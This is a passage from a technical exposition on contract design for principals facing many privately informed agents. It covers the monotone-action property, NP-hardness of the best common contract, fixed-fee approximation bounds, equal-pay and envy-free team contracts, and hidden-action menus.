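| Gap between agents 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 |
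| Gap between agents 2 and 3 | 4 | 1 |

Each agent has lower costs than the one before at both actions, so the agents are clearly ranked by strength. Suppose the principal pays 7 for A and 6 for B. After costs, agent 1 gets 1 from A and 0 from B, agent 2 gets 2 and 3, and agent 3 gets 6 and 4. Agents 1 and 3 therefore choose A, and agent 2 chooses B. If B is the higher action, agent 3 chooses a lower action than agent 2. If A is the higher action, agent 2 chooses a lower action than agent 1.

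The cost gap between agents 1 and 2 is larger at action B, while the cost gap between agents 2 and 3 is larger at action A. Each pair still has the monotone-action property under its own order of the actions, but the two orders conflict.

The principal may even prefer this pattern. If both actions bring a reward of 12, the best schedule pays 6 for A and 4 for B. The agents again choose A, B, A, and the principal earns 6 + 8 + 6 = 20. The principal earns at most 19 under any schedule where the choices rise with strength, whichever action is ranked higher.

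### Why the payment formula and the algorithm fail

The formula for the cheapest payments only ensures that no agent gains by copying the next weaker one. Suppose the principal wants agents 1, 2 and 3 to take actions A, B and A. The principal must pay agent 1 at least 6 for A. Agent 2 could take A and keep 1, so the payment for B must be 4. Agent 3 could take B and keep 2, so the formula gives a payment of 3 for A. But the payment for A is already 6, and a common contract cannot set two payments for the same action.

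Agent 3 would rather copy agent 1 than agent 2, because copying agent 1 brings a payment of 6 at a cost of 1. Agent 3's rent is therefore 5, not 2. In terms of Rochet's paths, the direct step from agent 1 to agent 3 totals 5, while the path through agent 2 totals only 2. Under increasing differences, the path through agent 2 would total at least as much as the direct step.

The principal can still find the cheapest payments for any one assignment, because Rochet's condition and formula do not depend on increasing differences. As *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) sets out, applying them means looking for negative cycles and shortest paths in a graph, which standard algorithms do quickly. Choosing the assignment is harder. With 20 agents and 20 actions plus the zero action, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ assignments, compared with the 138 billion that are weakly increasing.

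The dynamic programme doesn't have to check every assignment because it treats the principal's payoff as a sum of virtual surpluses, one per agent. In the example, the virtual surpluses for A, B, A add up to 4 + 8 + 11 = 23, but the principal earns only 20. The sum is 3 too high because it leaves out part of agent 3's rent. That rent is the largest of several path totals, and such a maximum does not split into one term for agent 1's action and another for agent 2's.

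Running the programme anyway gives the wrong answer under either order. With B as the higher action, it selects A, B, B for a total of 22, but no payments can implement that selection. With A as the higher action, it finds a best total of 19, although 20 is achievable. A correct programme would have to keep track of the payments for all the actions already in use, because a later agent might prefer any of them. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

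### Strong NP-completeness

Xiao and colleagues prove that deciding whether some common contract can earn the principal at least a given amount is strongly NP-complete. This means that no fast algorithm can find the best common contract for every table of costs, unless P = NP.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some power of the size of the input. Here, the proposed solution is a payment schedule, and one checks it by finding each agent's best action and adding up the principal's earnings, which takes about n × m steps. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy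 Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls the biggest open problem in mathematics.

"Strongly" means that the problem stays NP-complete even if all the numbers in it are small compared with the size of the table. Some NP-complete problems are hard only because of large numbers. For example, dividing a list of weights into two equally heavy groups is easy if the weights are small whole numbers. The contract problem would stay hard even if all costs and rewards were rounded to small whole numbers.

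### The reduction

The proof translates an NP-complete problem, Not-All-Equal 3-SAT, into a contract problem. Not-All-Equal 3-SAT consists of a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of truth values gives every clause at least one true literal and at least one false one.

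For each variable x, Xiao and colleagues create two variable actions, one for x and one for its negation. For each clause, they create six clause actions. Three kinds of agents can take them:

| Agent | Can take | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variable agent (one for each variable) | Either action of that variable | 7 |
| Linking agent (one for each literal and each clause) | The action of that literal | 0 |
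| | Three of the clause's six actions, if the variable appears in the clause | 1 |
| Clause agent (one for each clause action) | That clause action | 0 |

Every other action costs an agent more than its reward, so the principal never wants the agent to take it. With N variables and M clauses, Xiao and colleagues suggest rewards of 13NM + 8 for a variable action and 13NM + 11 for a clause action. For a single clause with three variables, the rewards are 47 and 50.

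The payments for the variable actions encode the truth values. To hire a variable agent, the principal has to pay 7 for one of the variable's two actions and can pay 0 for the other. The literal whose action pays 0 counts as true. Linking agents for false literals collect 7 for a variable action that costs them nothing. Linking agents for true literals get nothing from their variable action, so they are indifferent between it and a clause action that pays 1, which just covers their cost. Ties are broken in the principal's favor, so these agents choose the clause action, from which the principal keeps 50 − 1 = 49 rather than the 47 from the variable action.

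For each variable in a clause, exactly one of the variable and its negation is true, so three of the clause's linking agents are available at a payment of 1. At least one of the clause's literals is true and at least one is false in six cases. Each of the six clause actions corresponds to one of these cases and is open to exactly the three linking agents available in that case.

If the clause has both a true and a false literal, the principal pays 1 for the matching clause action. Three linking agents move to it, and each brings in an extra 2. The clause agent, who would have worked without pay, now also receives 1. The net gain is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5.

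If the literals are all true or all false, no clause action is open to all three available agents. Paying for one action attracts at most two of them and gains 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Paying for two actions can attract all three, for a gain of 3 × 2 − 2 = 4.

With one clause, there are 15 agents and 12 actions. If the truth values satisfy the clause, the principal earns

- 3 × 40 = 120 from the variable agents;
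- 3 × 40 = 120 from the linking agents of false literals;
- 3 × 49 = 147 from the linking agents of true literals;
- 5 × 50 + 49 = 299 from the clause agents.

This brings the principal's earnings to 686. If the literals are all equal, the principal can earn at most 685. With more clauses, the target is again the amount the principal earns when every clause gains 5, and each clause whose literals are all equal leaves the principal at least 1 below that target.

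The proof must also rule out other payments that might reach the target. The rewards for variable actions are so large that the principal loses more by leaving even one variable agent idle than it could gain elsewhere. The principal might pay 8 for a clause action to attract linking agents who already get 7. But cutting that payment to 1 is better for the principal, because it saves 7 on the clause agent and loses at most 2 on each of three linking agents. Xiao and colleagues use adjustments like this to turn any schedule that reaches the target into one that pays 7 for one of each variable's two actions and 0 for the other. These payments give truth values that satisfy every clause.

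A fast algorithm for contracts would therefore also solve Not-All-Equal 3-SAT quickly. The translation creates N + 2NM + 6M agents and 2N + 6M actions, and its largest reward grows in proportion to NM, so the hardness result holds in the strong sense.

The agents in this construction cannot be ranked by strength, because a clause agent has a lower cost than a linking agent for one action and a higher cost for others. The proof by itself therefore does not settle how hard the problem is when agents are ranked at every action and only the gaps are out of order, as in the example with A and B.

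### When the problem is still easy

NP-completeness is a worst-case result. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm works for every table, but a particular table that violates increasing differences may be easy to solve.

The best payments are easy to find for a table with few agents, because the principal can go through all the assignments of actions to agents and find the cheapest payments for each. Two agents with 100 actions plus the zero action have only 101² = 10,201 assignments. A table with few actions is also easy, even with many agents. With two actions, A and B, each agent's choice changes only when the pair of payments crosses one of three lines. On each line, the agent is indifferent between two of the three options, which are A, B and doing nothing. With 1,000 agents, the 3,000 lines divide the possible payments into at most about 4.5 million regions, and the principal can find the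 best payments in each region and compare them.

More is known about special cases because economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem as a question about prices. A seller sets one price for each item, and each buyer takes the item with the largest value minus price, or nothing. To translate a contract into these terms, let the buyer's value be r(j) − c(i,j), the surplus from the action, and let the price be r(j) − t(j), the amount the principal keeps. The buyer's gain is then t(j) − c(i,j), and the seller's revenue is the principal's payoff. (Negative values can be set to 0, since the principal gains nothing from such actions.)

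*The Unit-Demand Envy-Free Pricing Problem* (Fernandes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2013) cites a result by Chen and Deng that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if every buyer places a positive value on at most two items. With three items per buyer, it is NP-hard, according to *On Revenue Maximization with Sharp Multi-Unit Demands* (2012). The number of items a buyer values corresponds, in the contract problem, to the number of actions at which the agent creates a positive surplus.

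Fernandes and colleagues also tested a general-purpose optimisation program on random markets in which buyers value about eight items on average. With their best formulation for small markets, the program found the exact optimum within an hour in all 60 markets with 100 buyers and 100 items, in 44 of 60 markets with 150 of each, and in none with 300 of each. For markets with 3,000 buyers and items, another formulation gave solutions that were on average 2%, 3% or 17% below a proven upper limit, depending on how the market was generated. These were random markets rather than real contracts, but the results show that moderately large problems can be manageable. Lance Fortnow argues more generally in Computational Complexity that P could differ from NP even though existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

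In the worst case, even a nearly optimal contract is hard to compute. In 2005, Guruswami and colleagues proved in *On Profit-Maximizing Envy-free Pricing* that the pricing problem is APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee revenue arbitrarily close to the best possible. Without any condition on costs, fast algorithms can still guarantee a share of the best revenue that shrinks only logarithmically with the number of agents. *Improved Hardness Results for Profit Maximization Pricing Problems with Unlimited Supply*, by Chalermsook, Chuzhoy and colleagues, shows that they can do little better, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. If the action is also hidden, Castiglioni and colleagues show that even a guarantee of this kind is NP-hard to achieve.

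### Real-valued actions

Xiao and colleagues also consider agents who can produce any reward x between 0 and 1, instead of choosing from a list of actions. Agent i's cost is a function c(i,x), which need not be continuous, with c(i,0) = 0. The principal announces a payment t(x) for every x. This problem is at least as hard as the one with a list, because any list can be turned into cost functions with steps.

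The construction first adds jM to the reward and to every agent's cost for action j, where M is larger than any reward or cost. The surplus from each action stays the same, but rewards and costs now both increase with j. Dividing all rewards and costs by the largest new reward puts the rewards between 0 and 1. The cost of producing x is then the cost of the first action whose reward is at least x.

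In the two-agent table of Xiao and colleagues, the rewards are 8 and 10, and M can be 11. The new rewards are then 19 and 32, which become 19/32 and 1 after dividing by 32. Agent 1 can produce anything up to 19/32 at a cost of 16/32, and anything above that at a cost of 31/32. For agent 2, the two costs are 15/32 and 24/32. Producing more within a step doesn't raise an agent's cost, so the principal has no reason to aim below the top of a step. The best payments of 5 and 3 become 16/32 and 25/32, and the principal earns 10/32 instead of 10.

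An algorithm for real-valued actions would therefore also solve the problem with a list of actions. The argument relies on costs that jump, so it does not show that the problem is hard for smooth cost functions. If stronger agents have lower marginal costs, the methods of Mussa and Rosen and of Guesnerie and Laffont still apply to continuous actions.

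## How much does one schedule for everyone cost the principal?

A principal who could give each agent a separate contract would pay each one exactly the cost of the efficient action and keep the whole surplus. The surplus from agent i, y(i), is the largest value of r(j) − c(i,j) over all actions, or 0 if no action has a positive surplus. In the three-agent example, the surpluses are 7, 12 and 16, so the principal would earn 35 with separate contracts, compared with 27 under the best common contract. The difference of 8 consists of 6 in rent and 2 in lost surplus.

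### Charging every agent the same fee

Xiao and colleagues show that the loss grows at most logarithmically with the number of agents, whatever their costs are. The principal picks an amount y and pays for each action its reward minus y, or nothing if that would be negative:

t(j) = max{r(j) − y, 0}.

This is like selling the job for a fee of y and letting the agent keep the reward. The fee is the same for every action that pays anything, so it does not affect which of those actions is best for the agent. An agent whose surplus y(i) is at least y takes an efficient action, keeps y(i) − y and leaves the principal y. An agent with a smaller surplus would lose by paying the fee, so the principal earns nothing from that agent, or a little if the agent takes an unpaid action that costs the agent nothing.

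To choose the fee, number the agents from the smallest surplus to the largest. A fee of y(i) attracts at least n − i + 1 agents, so it earns at least (n − i + 1)y(i). Let B be the largest of these n amounts. Then y(i) is at most B/(n − i + 1) for every agent, and adding up gives

y(1) + ... + y(n) ≤ B × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n).

With the best fee, the principal therefore earns at least the total surplus divided by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. This sum is about 1.8 for 3 agents, 2.9 for 10, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000.

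In the three-agent example, the principal earns 21, 24 and 16 from fees of 7, 12 and 16, respectively. The best of these fees, 12, gives payments of 0, 3 and 8 for actions 1, 2 and 3. Agent 1 refuses, and agents 2 and 3 both take action 3. The principal's 24 is well above the guaranteed 35/(11/6) ≈ 19.1 but below the optimum of 27. The optimal payments of 4, 6 and 8 leave the principal 6, 9 and 12 from the three actions, so the weakest agent can still work, at a smaller margin for the principal.

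Xiao and colleagues prove the guarantee for agents who can produce any reward between 0 and 1, then extend it to a list of actions by turning the list into step-shaped cost functions. The argument also works directly on a list. Their summary of the algorithm sorts the surpluses from largest to smallest, but the formula needs them sorted from smallest to largest, as in their proof. Finding the best fee takes about n × m operations plus a sort, so a principal can do it even for cost tables where finding the best contract is NP-complete.

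### Increasing differences do not improve the worst case

Increasing differences make the best contract easy to find, but they do not reduce the largest possible loss. Suppose there is one action, which brings a reward of 1, and four agents whose costs, from weakest to strongest, are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0. With a single action, increasing differences only require the gaps between the agents' costs to be positive, as they are here. The surpluses are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so separate contracts earn 25/12 in total. A common contract has only one payment to set.

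| Payment | Agents who work | Kept from each | Principal's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

Any payment between these amounts costs more without attracting another agent, so no common contract earns more than 1. The loss is a factor of 25/12 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, which equals the limit in the guarantee. With n agents whose costs are 0, 1/2, 2/3, ..., 1 − 1/n, the factor is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n.

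The principal in this example still earns at most 1 if we add a second action that brings the same reward at twice the cost. The gaps between agents' costs double from the first action to the second, so the costs still obey increasing differences. The second action costs each of the three weaker agents at least 1, so the principal cannot profit from having them take it. The strongest agent can do either action for free and takes whichever pays more.

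The loss is smaller if the agents' surpluses are similar, even if there are many agents. Suppose the largest surplus is K times the smallest. The k-th largest surplus is at most B/k and at most the largest surplus, and B is at least n times the smallest. Adding up these limits, we find that the best fee loses at most a factor of 1 + ln K. If no agent's surplus is more than twice another's, the principal can get at least 59% of the total.

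### Why a menu does not help

To earn 35 in the three-agent example, the principal must know which agent is which and be free to treat them differently. If the principal instead offers the three contracts as a menu, all three agents choose the one meant for agent 1. That contract pays 8 for action 2, while agent 2's pays 8 for action 3 and agent 3's pays 4 for action 3. Agent 2 gains 8 − 4 = 4 from agent 1's contract and agent 3 gains 8 − 2 = 6, but both would gain nothing from their own. The principal keeps 15 − 8 = 7 from each agent, or 21 in total, which is less than the best common contract earns.

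No menu of contracts does better than a common contract. Agents who take the same action all choose the contract that pays the most for it, so the menu works like a single schedule. This argument fails when the action is hidden, because two types who take the same action can have different chances of each outcome.

### One payment for every success

The fixed fee is also a problem when results are uncertain, because an agent who buys the job has to pay the fee even after failing, which limited liability rules out. *Anonymous Contracts* (Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for agents who each have their own task. If agent i works, at a cost of c(i), the task succeeds with probability q(i) and brings the principal 1. The principal sees who succeeded but not who worked.

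A principal who can tailor the payment to each agent offers agent i a payment of c(i)/q(i) for a success and again keeps the whole surplus. But less able agents then receive more for the same result. If two agents both succeed half the time and their costs are 0.1 and 0.01, the principal pays them 0.2 and 0.02 for a success.

If the principal instead pays everyone the same amount for a success, the problem is equivalent to offering one contract to an agent of unknown type. When all agents have the same chance of success, the worst-case loss is again of order log n. It can be much larger when their chances differ. Suppose that ten agents have success probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/1024, and that each agent's cost is 1/2048 below that probability. Each agent then produces the same surplus, but the principal can keep only half as much per success if the payment must be high enough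 to motivate an agent with twice the chance of success. With any single payment, the principal earns less than the surplus of two agents, while paying each agent a different amount would earn the surplus of all ten.

The payment for a success could also depend on how many agents succeed. Brüstle and colleagues show that, under limited liability, this barely improves the worst case. It also makes each agent's best choice depend on what the others do. Suppose that agent 1 has a 2% chance of success at a cost of 0.01, agent 2 has a 99% chance at a cost of 0.495, and the principal pays 1/2 to an agent who is the only one to succeed. In one equilibrium, only agent 1 works and the principal earns 0.01, while in another, only agent 2 works and the principal earns 0.495. Paying the same for every success leads to only one equilibrium.

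If payments can be negative, the worst-case loss falls back to order log n. If the agents also all have different chances of success, the principal can recover the full surplus. An agent who is more likely to succeed has, on average, fewer successful colleagues, so a payment that depends on the number of successes can have a different expected value for each agent. All successful agents are still paid the same amount, but some of the payments may have to be fines for succeeding.

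### Equal pay in a team

Some employers pay people alike. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026), in *Equal-Pay Contracts*, cite public-sector pay scales based on rank or seniority, and universities that give everyone who wins an outside grant the same percentage on top of their base salary. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts*, cite chain stores with standard hourly rates and the British cooperative Suma Wholefoods, which pays all its workers equally. They also acknowledge that highly skilled workers may find equal pay unfair or earn more elsewhere. Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in Spain, instead caps the ratio of highest to lowest pay, with caps from 3 to 9 depending on the cooperative.

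Both papers study a team whose members work on one project. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and promises each hired agent a share of the reward if it does. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) gives an example with two agents who each have a cost of 0.05. Agent 1's work raises the chance of success by 0.5 and agent 2's by 0.25. A success is worth 1, so agent 1 needs a share of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and agent 2, who contributes less, needs twice that, 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The principal does best to hire both, which leaves her 0.7 of the reward and a 0.75 chance of success, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525.

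With equal pay, each agent must get 0.2, and the principal keeps 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. If the principal hires only agent 1, for 0.1, it also keeps 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

A joint outcome changes the problem in several ways:

- An agent who does nothing still collects a share if the others succeed. Even tailored contracts therefore leave the agents some rent, and the principal cannot keep the whole surplus.
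- All shares come out of the same reward, so hiring another agent reduces what the principal keeps from everyone's work.
- The principal can choose whom to hire and give everyone else nothing. A common contract is open to every agent.

The loss from equal pay is therefore measured against the best tailored contract, not the whole surplus. Ding and colleagues show that, for n agents, this loss is at most a factor of order log n if each agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one. They rank the agents by their shares under the best tailored contract, largest first, and divide them into groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the principal hires only one group and pays every member the largest share in that group. The earlier groups together have one fewer member than this group, and each of those agents had at least that share, as did this group's top member, so total pay is no higher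 than under the tailored contract. Since there are only about log₂ n groups, the best one brings in at least about 1/log₂ n of the tailored contract's reward.

Feldman and colleagues improve the limit to order log n / log log n and show that no better one is possible. In their example, the agents' contributions are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The shares they need are in the same proportions and add up to 1/2. If we scale the contributions so that the project is certain to succeed when everyone works, a principal with tailored contracts hires everyone and keeps 0.5. Under equal pay, a principal with 100 agents does best by hiring the top three and keeps about 0.25. With a million agents, the principal hires only seven or eight and keeps about 0.14. The loss can be greater if the last person to join adds far more than the others. In another of their examples, a complete team earns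 a bonus and the loss is at least √n/16.

Equal pay can also make the best contract easier to find. If the agents' contributions are additive, a fast algorithm finds the best equal-pay contract, while finding the best tailored contract is NP-hard. But when the principal pays for individual actions, the best common contract is hard to find in general, while separate contracts are trivial to find.

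Allowing some inequality reduces the loss, but the permitted ratio has to grow with the team to keep the loss bounded. Ding and colleagues show that if the highest share can be up to √n times the lowest, a principal with a large team can get at least a third of what tailored contracts would earn. Feldman and colleagues show that allowing a ratio of γ raises earnings by at most a constant times γ, so the worst-case loss under a fixed ratio such as Mondragon's grows with team size. For two agents and a ratio of β, Ding and colleagues find that the largest possible loss is a factor of 1 + 1/√(β + 1), which is 1.71 for equal pay, 1.5 for a ratio of 3 and 1.32 for a ratio of 9.

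These figures leave out any gain from fairness. Chen and colleagues cite Akerlof and Yellen's finding that workers reduce their effort when they are paid less than they consider fair.

### Envy instead of equal pay

Chen and colleagues also propose a less strict rule, which allows different shares as long as no agent would gain by exchanging shares with a teammate, given that everyone decides again whether to work after the exchange. In their two-agent example, the tailored shares of 0.1 and 0.2 fail this test. Agent 1 gets 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.025. If the agents exchanged shares, agent 2 would stop working, but agent 1 would get 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.05. If agent 1's share is raised to 0.133, it would no longer gain from the exchange.

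| | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored shares | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.525 |
| No envy | 0.133 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Equal pay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

If each agent adds less to a larger team, the best contract without envy always sets a minimum share and gives more to agents who need more to be willing to work. Such a contract earns the principal at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract. In large teams, the principal can therefore lose nearly as much with it as with equal pay, compared with tailoring each agent's share.

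When the principal pays for individual actions, ruling out envy is equivalent to offering a common contract. On a common schedule, no agent prefers another's action and payment, because every agent could have chosen them. Conversely, if no agent envies another, agents who take the same action receive the same payment, so the principal can post all the payments on one schedule. The principal then loses at most a factor of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n.

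There is no such limit if each task can go to only one agent. Castiglioni, Chen and Li (2025), in *Algorithmic Fair Contracts*, study a principal who assigns every task to some agent and attaches to each task a share of its reward. They have in mind ride-hailing and delivery platforms, where equal pay may not be fair because the same payment is worth less to someone with higher costs. An agent envies another if it would be better off with the other's tasks, and the shares attached to them, than with its own.

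The principal's loss can be unlimited even with two agents and one task. Suppose that a success is worth 1, that agent 1 always succeeds at a cost of 1/2, and that agent 2 succeeds 1% of the time at no cost. The principal would like to give agent 1 the task and a share of 1/2, and keep the other 1/2. But agent 2 would then envy agent 1, because agent 2 would have a 1% chance of getting 1/2 at no cost. To avoid envy, the principal has to give the task to agent 2. The principal then earns at most 0.01, even if agent 2 gets no share. The loss would be even greater if agent 2's chance of success were smaller.

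Allowing a little envy limits the principal's worst-case loss. If no agent may envy another by more than ε, where ε is at most 1/4, the worst-case loss is a factor of at least 1/(4ε) and at most min(m, n²) times that, for m tasks and n agents. In the example, agent 2's envy is only 0.005, so a principal who may ignore that much can give agent 1 the task and keep 1/2.

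## Does the property survive when the principal sees only a noisy outcome?

When the action is hidden, the principal can pay only for outcomes, which depend on luck as well as the action. If the same action gives every agent the same chances of each outcome, stronger agents still choose weakly higher actions, whatever the principal pays. But the principal cannot obtain some of the weakly increasing assignments of actions to agents that it could obtain if it saw the action. If agents differ in what their actions achieve as well as in their costs, a stronger agent may choose a lower action than a weaker one.

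### Paying for outcomes

Alon and colleagues study one agent of unknown type. The agent's type is c, its cost per unit of effort, and a lower c means a stronger type. Action i takes e(i) units of effort, so it costs the agent c × e(i). Action i leads to outcome k with probability F(i,k). The principal knows the efforts and the probabilities, which are the same for every type, but sees neither c nor the action. It promises a payment t(k) ≥ 0 for each outcome k.

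The agent's expected payment for action i is

T(i) = Σ F(i,k) t(k), summed over the outcomes k,

and the agent picks the action with the largest T(i) − c × e(i). This is the agent's problem from the model with visible actions, with the expected payment T(i) in place of the payment for action i. Two types who take the same action expect the same payment, so the expected payments cancel in the proof of the monotone-action property, as the payments did before. The cost gap between two types grows with effort. Under any single contract, a stronger type therefore chooses at least as much effort as a weaker one. The argument works for any costs with increasing differences, not only for costs of the product form.

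The property holds for any payment schedule, including one that pays less for a better outcome. Dütting and colleagues point out that the best contract for a hidden action sometimes does this. Agents also need not be risk-neutral. If they all value money in the same way, and separately from the cost of work, their expected utility from the payment replaces T(i) and cancels too.

Noise reduces the principal's control. When actions are visible, the principal can set the payment for each one separately, but when they are hidden, the expected payments for all the actions depend on the same few payments for outcomes. In an example from Alon and colleagues, a small outcome is worth 10 to the principal and a large one is worth 30.

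| | Effort | Chance of small outcome | Chance of large outcome | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | t(small) |
| Action 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | [t(small) + t(large)]/2 |
| Action 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 | t(large) |

The agent can also take a zero action, which takes no effort and leads to a third outcome, worth nothing. The principal can therefore tell when the agent has done no work, and pays 0 in that case. Action 2 is an even mixture of actions 1 and 3, so its expected payment is always halfway between theirs.

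The agent is equally likely to be a weak type, with a cost of 4 per unit of effort, or a strong type, with a cost of 1. If the principal pays 4 for the small outcome and 8 for the large one, the expected payments for the three actions are 4, 6 and 8. The weak type gets 0 from action 1 and would lose from action 2 or 3. The strong type gets 3 from action 1, 3 from action 2 and −2 from action 3. It takes action 2 because the tie is broken in favor of the action that earns the principal more. The principal earns 10 − 4 = 6 from the weak type and 20 − 6 = 14 from the strong type, or 10 on average. Checking each assignment of actions to types shows that no other single contract earns more.

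### Menus of contracts

If the principal can see the action, a menu is no better than a single contract. If the action is hidden, a menu can be better. Alon and colleagues give one for this example:

- a contract meant for the weak type, which pays 4 for the small outcome and 0 for the large one;
- a contract meant for the strong type, which pays 0 for the small outcome and 14 for the large one.

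The weak type chooses its own contract, takes action 1 and gets 0. The strong type gets 14 − 10 = 4 from its own contract by taking action 3. It could get at most 4 − 1 = 3 from the weak type's contract. The principal earns 6 from the weak type and 30 − 14 = 16 from the strong type, an average of 11.

If a single contract paid 4 for the small outcome and 14 for the large one, the strong type would choose action 2 instead of action 3, because action 2 would pay 9 on average and leave it with 9 − 3 = 6. To keep the strong type on action 3, the contract would have to raise the payment for the large outcome to 18, and the principal would then earn only 9 on average. The menu makes action 2 less attractive because the strong type has to give up the payment for the small outcome to get the contract that pays 14 for the large one.

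The strong type's rent is 4, although it could get only 3 by copying the weak type. The extra 1 arises because the principal can't observe the action. If the strong type's contract paid 13 for the large outcome and nothing for the small one, the strong type would get 3 from action 3 but 6.5 − 3 = 3.5 from action 2. The principal could remove this advantage by fining the agent 1 for the small outcome, which would lower the payoff from action 2 to 3, but limited liability rules out fines. As Alon and colleagues note, limited liability never changes which assignments are implementable, because the principal can add the same amount to all payments. However, it can change how much the principal must pay to implement them.

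The monotone-action property also holds for menus. Each type could choose the other's contract and take the action intended for the other, and neither may gain by doing so. This gives the two inequalities of the original proof, except that each type's expected payment from its own contract replaces the payment for its action. Adding them cancels the expected payments, so the strong type's effort must be at least as high as the weak type's. Alon and colleagues conclude that every implementable assignment is monotone, for any number of types.

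### A monotone assignment that no contract can obtain

When actions are visible, the principal can implement every weakly increasing assignment. For example, it can get both types to take action 2 by paying 12 for that action and nothing for any other. This assignment is weakly increasing because the two efforts are equal. Alon and colleagues show that when the action is hidden, neither a single contract nor a menu can implement this assignment.

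Under a single contract, the expected payment rises by the same step from action 1 to action 2 as from action 2 to action 3. The two types need different steps:

- Moving from action 1 to action 2 costs the weak type an extra (3 − 1) × 4 = 8. It takes action 2 only if the step is at least 8.
- Moving from action 2 to action 3 costs the strong type an extra (10 − 3) × 1 = 7. It stays at action 2 only if the step is at most 7.

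If the principal knew which type it faced, it could induce either type to take action 2, using a step between 8 and 28 for the weak type or between 2 and 7 for the strong type. No single step works for both because these ranges do not overlap.

A menu can give each type a contract with the right step, but the strong type then prefers the weak type's contract. Both types are meant to take action 2, so the two contracts must have the same expected payment for it, T. Otherwise both types would choose the contract that pays more for it. The weak type's contract must have a step of at least 8, so its expected payment for action 3 is at least T + 8. The strong type would get at least T + 8 − 10 = T − 2 by choosing this contract and taking action 3, but only T − 3 by choosing its own contract and taking action 2.

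The strong type gains by changing its contract and its action together. It would not gain from taking the weak type's contract and staying with action 2, because the expected payment is the same. It would not gain from taking action 3 under its own contract either, if that contract has a suitable step. Checking the two deviations separately would therefore miss the problem.

The assignment fails because the types' costs are too far apart. For a type with cost per unit c, the step must lie between 2c and 7c. Two types can share action 2 if their ranges overlap, which happens when the weaker type's cost per unit is at most 3.5 times the stronger type's. If the strong type's cost per unit were 2 instead of 1, any step from 8 to 14 would work for both types.

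### The deviation plan

Alon and colleagues give a condition that identifies exactly which assignments are implementable. Imagine one agent of each type, and a plan that tells each of them which contract to choose and which action to take, possibly at random. Alon and colleagues call this a deviation plan. An assignment is not implementable if some plan

- produces, under every contract, the same outcome probabilities as if the intended type had taken the intended action;
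- costs the agents less in total than doing as intended.

If there is no such plan, the assignment is implementable.

To write this as a formula, let x(c) be the action intended for type c, and let λ(c,c′,i) be the probability that the plan has type c choose the contract meant for type c′ and take action i. For each type c, these probabilities add up to 1. The requirement on outcomes is

Σ λ(c,c′,i) F(i,k) = F(x(c′),k) for every type c′ and outcome k,

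summed over the types c and actions i. The requirement on costs is

Σ λ(c,c′,i) × c × e(i) < Σ c × e(x(c)),

where the left side sums over all c, c′ and i, and the right side over all c. (Alon and colleagues write ≥ in the requirement on outcomes, but since probabilities add up to 1, this amounts to equality.) The condition does not depend on how likely each type is.

Under the plan in the example, the strong type takes action 3, the weak type takes action 1, and each picks either contract with probability one half. Under each contract, the small and large outcomes are then equally likely, as if the intended type had taken action 2. The plan costs 10 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 14, while the intended assignment costs 3 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 15.

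To see why such a plan rules out the assignment, suppose the principal tries to implement it by offering the strong type a contract that pays 6 for the small outcome and 18 for the large one, and the weak type a contract that pays 4 and 20. The expected payment for action 2 is 12 under both contracts.

| | On the strong type's contract | On the weak type's contract | Average | Payoff from doing as intended |
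|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong type takes action 3 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Weak type takes action 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The plan gives the two types 9 + 1 = 10 in total, 1 more than doing as intended. The gain is 1 for any payments, because the outcomes under each contract have the same probabilities as before, so the principal pays the same total on average while the agents save 1 in cost. At least one of the deviations must therefore be profitable. With these payments, each type would gain from taking the contract meant for the other.

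The converse follows from strong duality, a theorem in linear programming (maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints). The incentive constraints are linear inequalities in the payments. If no payments satisfy them all, strong duality implies that some weighted sum of the constraints is contradictory, and the weights form a deviation plan.

The condition contains two older ones as special cases. With only one type, the plan can only replace the intended action with a mixture of other actions. The condition then becomes a 1991 result by Hermalin and Katz, restated by Dütting and colleagues, that an action is implementable if and only if no mixture of other actions produces the same outcome probabilities at a lower cost. Action 2 passes this test for each type separately, because an even mixture of actions 1 and 3 takes 5.5 units of effort on average, compared with 3 for action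 2. If each action leads with certainty to its own outcome, the plan can only exchange the assigned actions among the types, and the condition becomes Rochet's. When both type and action are hidden, a plan can exchange and mix at the same time, as in the example.

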